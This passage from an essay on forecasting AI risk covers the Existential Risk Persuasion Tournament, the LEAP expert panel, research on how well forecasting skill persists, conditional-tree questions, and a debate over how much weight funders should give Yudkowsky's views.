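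Respondents did not all have the same information. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best known SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organizers did not update the figures on the survey page until several weeks after the survey opened. Some early respondents were therefore forecasting from a much lower starting point, so differences between their scores and those of later respondents partly reflect when they answered.

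In January, the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion in AI Digest's second survey, which covers 2026. The questions will resolve after the end of the year.

The surveys' organizers chose questions suited to a view of the future much like the one in AI 2027, and about half of the 2025 questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Respondents could earn points for estimating benchmark scores, but they got no credit for noticing a development the organizers had not thought of. Kokotajlo's remark in 2021 that models would run longer before answering was impressive largely because so few people were discussing the possibility, which is also why Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky left no probabilities for it to compare with his.

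## Tournaments and expert panels on AI

Most of AI Digest's respondents were its own readers, and the survey covered a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock, Karger and Josh Rosenberg run, recruits specialists and superforecasters and asks both groups the same questions about the next few years and about 2100. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock began planning this work in 2021, after some people claimed to have predicted a catastrophe like COVID-19. The two men looked for a systematic survey of what a large group expected from such risks but found none. They organized the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

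### How the 2022 tournament worked

The organizers spent about six months defining the outcomes, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Neither definition covers a future in which AI takes permanent control but most people survive. AI Impacts included that possibility when it surveyed researchers, so its median of 10% is not comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction.

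To find experts, the organizers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The tournament had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post about the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table has AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

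Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. They also had to explain their reasoning, and together wrote more than five million words.

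Teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that would settle soon, the organizers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Few people would try harder for a bonus in 2100, so the distant questions used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts without payment, then earned money for closely predicting the forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts.

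The published results are mostly group medians. If five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 20%, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.5%, with nearly all of the mean coming from one person. A single extreme answer has little effect on a median, but the median also doesn't show how worried the most worried members are.

### What the two groups said about AI

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
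|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The medians are less than three percentage points apart, but the ratio matters more to anyone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause. The experts' median is imprecise because only 29 experts answered. A rough 95% interval for it runs from the tenth-lowest answer to the twentieth-lowest, and the answers varied widely.

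The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts do not simply exaggerate every small risk. The geological record gives some idea of how often such events happen, which Karger thinks is why the groups agreed, but there is no such record for AI.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it would improve. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

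A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225%, and the experts put it at 6%, up from 2%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap.

Months of argument did not resolve the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. At the start, the median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so most of the movement came from the experts. Karger gives this shift little weight because the test that found it statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent, although the participants had been talking to each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,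 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* treats this as a failure of the plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and reach a consensus.

The format may have been partly to blame. One participant recalled a team of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week and arrived after the participant had forgotten the question. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others childish. He still thinks people engaged more deeply than in any earlier study of these risks, and notes that critics can always ask for more hours of debate.

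The two groups were closer on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

### How accurate the forecasts were by mid-2025

Three years later the institute scored the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, says that 38 of 172 questions had resolved. The total of 172 probably counts each deadline as a separate question.

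Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

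Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that did not happen. When an unlikely event does not happen, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores worse than a formula that gave it 0%, even if 10% was a sensible estimate.

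The results were different for AI benchmarks. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the progress that actually occurred. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
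| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups did badly. Treating each result as a yes-or-no event and each group's average as a single forecast gives Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

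The experts were clearly less wrong, but the strength of this evidence is hard to judge. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, which would be right only if the four results were independent. They were not, because they all had the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. If they were four measurements of a single surprise, the ratio would be closer to 3 to 1. If the correlation between any two results were 0.5, the four questions would provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

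The experts may also have done better on AI because experts tend to expect progress in their own field. On both AI and climate technology, the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Four related AI results can't show whether the AI experts understood their subject better or were optimists whose field happened to advance quickly.

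### Whether worried forecasters were more accurate

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck affects a score based on 38 questions, so the range is wider for the correlation between risk estimates and actual skill. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, that range is about −0.21 to 0.21. The result therefore rules out a strong correlation in either direction but not a modest one.

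Karger had expected unclear results. Before the questions resolved, he had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts were close on almost all short-run questions. Similar forecasts get similar scores, so scoring these questions could do little to show which group was more accurate. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement on near-term AI outcomes than on AI risk.

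AI experts were more worried and also did better on the AI questions, yet worry and accuracy were unrelated. These findings are compatible because a pattern between groups need not hold among the people within them. Karger said in 2024 that experts who expected very different spending on AI training gave similar estimates of the risk.

A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offered a small piece of evidence on the other side. Scott Alexander had picked out a few forecasters with unusually strong results in his 2023 contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader, who shared the higher estimates, admitted that the sample was tiny and that people with this view are more likely to notice such a pattern.

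Karger and colleagues draw a less flattering conclusion about the most worried participants, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and who overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no embarrassing result is due soon. But anyone who thinks the danger begins only once AI surpasses humans, as Yudkowsky does, would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are better evidence of poor judgment, because the participants could have checked what other people thought by asking them.

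The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

### The continuing expert panel

A single tournament goes out of date quickly, and this one closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2025 the institute launched a panel that answers new questions every month. The project, usually known as LEAP, aims to map the full range of opinion among experts and the public, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel is much larger than the tournament's group of AI experts. For *Wave 2* (2025), the institute collected answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60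 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In the fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 figure almost five years early. The institute said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best AI systems.

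The two percentages make the size of the error look more certain than it is. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a model that scores five out of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The problems also change every quarter, and the forecast resolves on the best score, so one easy set can raise the result permanently. The median forecast for 2026 is still too low, whatever happens in the rest of the year.

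The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about METR's time horizon. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. Panelists predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already close to the medians with more than seven months to go. One more doubling would take the horizon to 6.2 hours, well above all three medians. The forecasts were probably too low, but the final result won't be known until the year ends.

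These misses are in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament. The two sets are correlated because both involve how quickly language models improve at tasks with clear right answers. Forecasters do not always guess too low on such tasks. For example, AI Digest's respondents overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified.

Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the fourth wave, experts still tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed. In the eighth, the median superforecaster gave even odds that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters' average forecast of how much AI will have changed society by 2040 also rose more than experts' over nine months, by 0.39 points compared with 0.20, on a ten-point scale where electricity is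 an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. One would hope to see this from forecasters who had underestimated AI, although a large revision does not show that the new forecast is right.

The panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, on the condition that they do, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%. If the medians are treated as one person's beliefs and the probability is assumed to rise evenly between the two dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

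### Who agrees to take part

Karger calls the tournament's experts a convenience sample, meaning they were available and willing to take part rather than randomly selected. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often treat AI as a leading risk. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

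Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters generally are. He is somewhat reassured that his experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, but those surveys also depended on who chose to answer.

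Of the experts who joined, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that a months-long tournament is an ordinary commitment for a superforecaster but a strange one for an academic, so the remaining experts may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Karger accepts that the dropouts make it hard to measure how far debate changed people's minds, but he does not think they affected the final medians much, because those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. That does not address the reader's concern, which was that the people who stayed may have been unusual from the start.

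The institute changed its methods in response. Karger said its later work would use separate surveys, which take less time than four months of online discussion. He also admired AI Impacts' approach, which starts from a defined list of computer science authors, so readers at least know which population the respondents came from.

### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Researchers then asked the same people again, this time listing eight or ten events of known low probability and asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, a drop by a factor of 750,000,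 and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

Nobody learned anything in between that could justify such a change, so at least one set of answers is a poor measure of what people believed. The lower numbers are not clearly the better measure, because when the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have wanted to say that extinction is very unlikely without having a number in mind. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, illustrated the opposite problem when she told an interviewer she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction but, when pressed for a number, said about 15%.

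Giving forecasters examples of known probabilities can also improve their forecasts. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check answers about stings against death records to find out which way of asking works best. They can't do this for extinction, so they have to assume that the same method will work there.

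An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected smaller effects on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed that the effects would be smaller but replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. An effect a third as large as the one seen in the public, measured in powers of ten, would cut the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.004%. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second version on either group.

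Readers also disagreed about which of the two changes mattered. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so asking for odds would by itself lower the answers. Another suspected that the list of rare events was responsible, and proposed testing this by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with more common ones, such as a die landing on five. Until someone separates the two effects, researchers who report a 2% chance of extinction from a survey should at least state how they asked the question.

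This problem affects near-term forecasts less, since few of them involve probabilities of one in a million, and a badly distorted forecast will get a bad score. But it can still affect them, since AI Impacts described full automation in two ways and got median dates that were decades apart.

### Paying for forecasts of the distant future

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find early events that stand in for the distant outcome. They proposed also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

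Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public that supports the idea. One group answered short-run questions with no reward for accuracy. A second group earned money for being accurate, and a third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both did better than the first. But superforecasters are known to be good at short-run questions, so predicting their answers is a sensible way to get close to the truth. Nobody knows whether this also holds for questions about 2100.

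In the tournament, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar and the institute also report that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other.

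The same post describes the tournament's long-range forecasts as "incentivized". Participants earned money for predicting what others would say, but the medians the institute reports come mostly from the unpaid question about participants' own beliefs. Someone who wanted to send a message about AI could have exaggerated their answer to that question without reducing their earnings.

### Famous names and group medians

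The institute publishes tournament results by group, so they provide little direct evidence about the people whose records are most in dispute. The results show that AI experts gave higher probabilities to recent progress than superforecasters did, but not whether Yudkowsky, Hanson or Marcus would have done better than either group. Scoring these three would require their own answers to the same questions.

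The group results still provide a baseline, which the gradings of old predictions lacked. Anyone who has published a probability on one of these questions can compare it with those that specialists and practised forecasters gave before the outcome was known. Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% for an olympiad gold medal look poor given the result, but superforecasters gave it 2.3%. LEAP's questions are public, so a prominent thinker who thinks the panel is wrong could answer next month's set and let readers compare the scores.

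## What near-term accuracy says about estimates of AI risk

If prominent thinkers answered the panel's monthly questions, readers could soon see who forecasts the next year or two of AI best. They would still have to decide what to infer from that about the chance of extinction by 2100. Yudkowsky told Christiano that the two of them would make similar forecasts until a sudden change arrived, and Bensinger expected to learn little from watching Yudkowsky or himself forecast the next advances. Results from the 2022 tournament give some support to their view, since its most and least worried participants made similar short-run forecasts.

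Such overlap makes it hard to tell from near-term events which view of AI is right. It makes it less hard to tell who has good judgment, because people who share a view of AI can still differ in skill.

### When opposed views make similar forecasts

Suppose one view of AI puts the risk of extinction at 20% and gives a 60% chance to each of ten near-term events. A rival view puts the risk at 1% and gives each event 55%. Each event that happens favours the first view by 0.60/0.55, or 1.09 to 1. If all ten happen and are independent, the combined ratio is still only 2.4 to 1.

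Even that overstates the evidence, because only about six of the ten events should happen if the first view is right. Each of the four that don't happen multiplies the odds against that view by 0.45/0.40, which brings the combined ratio down to 1.05 to 1. A reader who started with even odds on the two views would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 10.5% to 10.7%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 600 such questions on average.

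As Christiano told Yudkowsky, people who rely on this argument also have to give up ordinary AI progress as evidence for their own view.

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 replies that people who are well calibrated over three years have a better chance over 30, and that people without that calibration could easily do worse than chance. This reply is about forecasters' judgment, not about which view is right. The argument depends on forecasting skill lasting and carrying over from short-term questions to long-term ones. Researchers have some evidence on both points, but little of it covers decades.

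### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. A later review, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), measures that stability using data on 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock's group entered in the IARPA tournaments. Half of the questions were open for 81 days or less.

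The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between the scores, which is high for halves of only about 21 questions. People's rankings were less consistent from one season of the tournament to the next, with correlations of only 0.37 in one case and 0.44 in another. Both halves came from the same period, when a forecaster's effort and methods probably changed little, while a new season brought new events.

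If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between seasons is 0.4, the better of two randomly chosen forecasters this season has about a 63% chance of doing better again next season. With a correlation of 0.74, the chance is about 77%. A good record therefore does help predict future accuracy, but much less reliably than a league table suggests.

Tetlock's original study of experts comes closest to testing Jotto999's claim. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones, and that the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. Skill carried over less well between subjects, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.31 between questions inside and outside an expert's specialty. These results support the claim, but most of the study's questions settled within five years, so "long-term" did not mean 30 years.

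Calibration may also be the wrong skill to judge forecasters by. In the Good Judgment data, most participants were fairly well calibrated, and the best ones stood out by their discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. People's discrimination on one half of their questions predicted their accuracy on the other half better than their calibration did (0.57 against 0.36). Checking only whether an AI-risk forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time will therefore miss much of what separates the best forecasters from the rest.

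According to the review, experts in Tetlock's study whom governments and journalists consulted more often tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. The review also reports that people in the Good Judgment data whose forecasts stayed close to the group's were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.60 between closeness on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other. A crowd usually knows most of what there is to know about a question covering the next three months. Nobody has shown that this holds for extinction, and a rule that favours people near the consensus would mark down anyone who gives a 95% chance of doom, whether or not they are right.

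### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

Evidence about accuracy over longer periods is rare, partly because forecasts are loosely worded. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody publishes reliable figures on the subject any more.

One exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, along with questions about secessions and border changes. The last questions resolved in 2022. The Brier scores in the table are averages over all three periods.

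| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Experts' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score | Added error per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 (23%) | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Experts clearly did better than the others on nuclear weapons. Over 10 and 25 years they also easily beat two formulas, one that always predicted no change and one that used the actual frequency of changes. Experts had no advantage on borders, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast with time. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls faster on subjects where expertise doesn't help even in the short run. If this holds beyond these two subjects, short-run results would let us identify which subjects are worth forecasting decades ahead.

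Everyone in the study overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but specialists in nuclear proliferation did so less than the others. The researchers had suspected that the specialists would exaggerate the danger because it made their own work look important. Critics often suspect AI-risk researchers of the same thing.

The researchers also found that the experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A forecaster's record over 25 years can therefore depend on whether one rare disaster happened, and the disaster that people fear from AI is at least as hard to predict.

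These results show only that some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. There were just four nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues asked for quick guesses. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The same scale would have rounded almost every superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction to zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects with well-understood causes, to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. AI changes quickly, and no one has ever observed the outcome being forecast.

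A person can also be right about every short period and wrong about a long one. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments which found that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up. A forecaster with an excellent record on one-year questions could make this mistake in a forecast for 2100, and readers couldn't detect it from that record.

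### Finding near-term questions that bear on the risk

Most near-term questions provide little evidence about the risk of human extinction from AI, but some may provide more than others. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for these more informative questions in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person which plausible events would greatly change their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team of question writers then turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

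Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, judged how informative the questions were. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if the event happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much learning the answer to a question would reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction, on average.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and some other event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the forecaster will raise the extinction estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 5%. Learning whether the event happens would remove, on average, about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, as measured by entropy, the standard measure in information theory. If the event had only a 1% chance but would still raise the estimate to 30%, the average reduction would be only 0.5%, because the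 event would almost certainly not happen, and the estimate would then hardly move.

The researchers compared their best questions with ten that had attracted many forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the ones from those platforms.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
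| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or other parts of life by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% |
| Kurzweil wins his public bet that a machine will pass a Turing test (popular question) | 0.27% |
| A popular question about AI and films | 0.00% |

The average interview question removes a little over 1% of the uncertainty, about nine times as much as the average popular question, which removes about 0.1%. The best question for 2030 removes less than 4%. The superforecasters rated one question higher, at 6.34%, but it resolves in 2050 and asks whether AI will have caused large numbers of deaths without an effective response. If it resolves yes, much of the harm that people wanted to foresee will already have happened.

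The averages also hide strong disagreement. For every question, at least one judge thought they would learn little or nothing from the answer, and a single judge's high rating could put a question at the top of the list. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

The measure shows how far people expect to change their minds, not how far they should or will. The revenue question offers an early check on whether they do what they expect. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, and they said they would multiply it by 2.5 if revenue kept doubling every two years. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. If the whole industry's revenue keeps doubling every two years until 2030, a much slower pace, these superforecasters should raise their estimate to about 0.6% or explain why they no longer count that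 growth as evidence.

### How far the best question would narrow the gap

The eight superforecasters had already spent a long time discussing AI risk with people who were much more worried. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this earlier project, which brought together 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. Afterwards, the superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still only 0.25%. The average was 16.8% among 11 concerned experts drawn from the project's list of candidates.

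Both groups considered the question about AI shutting people out of daily life the most informative of those resolving by 2030. It resolves yes if, for instance, AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year. If that happens, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 13.4 and the experts theirs by 1.9. McCaslin and colleagues do not report how the gap would change if the answer is no, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that superforecasters give the event a 1% chance and experts give it 5%.

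| Outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters | Concerned experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.25% | 16.8% | 16.6 | 67 |
| It happens | 3.4% | 32% | 28.6 | 10 |
| It does not happen | 0.22% | 16.0% | 15.8 | 73 |

If the event happens, both groups become more worried, and the gap between their estimates grows in percentage points even though the ratio shrinks. If it doesn't happen, which both groups presumably expect, the gap shrinks by less than 5%. Either way, most of the disagreement will remain after the question resolves, even though it was the best near-term question to come out of two dozen interviews.

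The groups also look for different kinds of evidence. Fifteen of the 21 experts interviewed said the best warnings would be signs of whether AI systems share human goals, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. A question about AI making purchases on its own ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030 but almost last with the superforecasters, at 0.02%. The researchers had picked it at random from the questions that did badly in an earlier screening. Only four to six experts answered each question, so its high rank with them may be luck. If it isn't, sceptics and worried experts could see the same event and disagree about whether it was evidence.

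### What a record is for

People use forecasters' records to decide whom to listen to, even if those records can't settle how dangerous AI is. Ngo and Shah argued about this at length in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Ngo thought that deferring to someone is useful mainly for learning which ideas to take seriously. Overconfidence is common even among experts with a deep understanding of their field, so he proposed correcting for it and then giving the corrected view significant weight. He gave Yudkowsky's general view of AI a weight of 15% to 20%.

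Garfinkel thought his readers had moved past asking whether to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. Shah said Ngo's position suited researchers, who need ideas, better than people who have to decide now how to spend money.

Ngo defended his position with an example. Suppose a funder is considering an organization whose only purpose is to help Yudkowsky work more effectively, and its value depends on whether his main claims are right. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who treats him like any other researcher uses 10%. A funder who halves his 90% for overconfidence and gives the result a weight of 30% gets

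0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The organization looks about twice as valuable to the second funder as to the first. Ngo considered this a small difference.

The calculation leaves out how much the organization would achieve compared with other uses of the money. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points with more energy and better project management, and that the rest of the field could reduce it by only 0.01. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, but the guess can still be used to test the argument. Suppose everyone else thinks the rest of the field could reduce the risk by one point and Yudkowsky could reduce it by 0.1. The table averages the two sides' estimates for different weights on Yudkowsky's view.

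| Weight on Yudkowsky's view | Reduction from helping him | Reduction from the rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 points | 0.95 points |
| 10% | 1.09 points | 0.90 points |
| 20% | 2.08 points | 0.80 points |

A funder who can support only one of the two should choose the rest of the field if the weight is 5% and Yudkowsky if it is 10%. The choice changes at about 8%. If his ten points should be five, it changes at about 15%, so overconfidence matters too. At a weight of 30%, the funder would choose Yudkowsky either way. Ngo is right that doubling a weight or halving an estimate often makes no difference, but it does when the choice is close, and a funder has to do the calculation to know whether it is.

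Accurate probabilities matter even more when an action could do harm. Suppose a policy does one unit of good if a claim is true and one unit of harm if it is false. The expected result is a gain of 0.8 units at 90% confidence in the claim, but a loss of 0.1 units at 45%. A participant in the discussion said that choices like this are common in nuclear policy and AI safety, where people with different views push in opposite directions. Ngo answered that people trying to do good should avoid projects whose expected benefits are less than twice their expected harms. A donor can follow this advice by finding another project, but a government that must either allow or forbid something doesn't have that option.

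Ngo later preferred to give each general view of AI a share of the money, to be spent on whatever is most important according to that view. He thought the exact shares would matter little because the priorities under each view would mostly require different things. Shah found the method reasonable but replied that they all require money, so cutting one view's weight from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the budget.

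They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo imagined a version of Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can influence the future, so his advice would be useless despite his excellent forecasts. Ngo concluded that we should judge people by how well their past advice would have worked, and use their predictions only as evidence of that. Shah thought past advice was the best guide in principle but very hard to assess. They rated several possible guides out of ten.

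| Guide to someone's future impact | Ease of judging (Shah) | Connection with impact (Shah) | Connection with impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibrated probabilities, 3 for beliefs that point the right way |
| Coherence of their general view | 3 | 2 | 5 |
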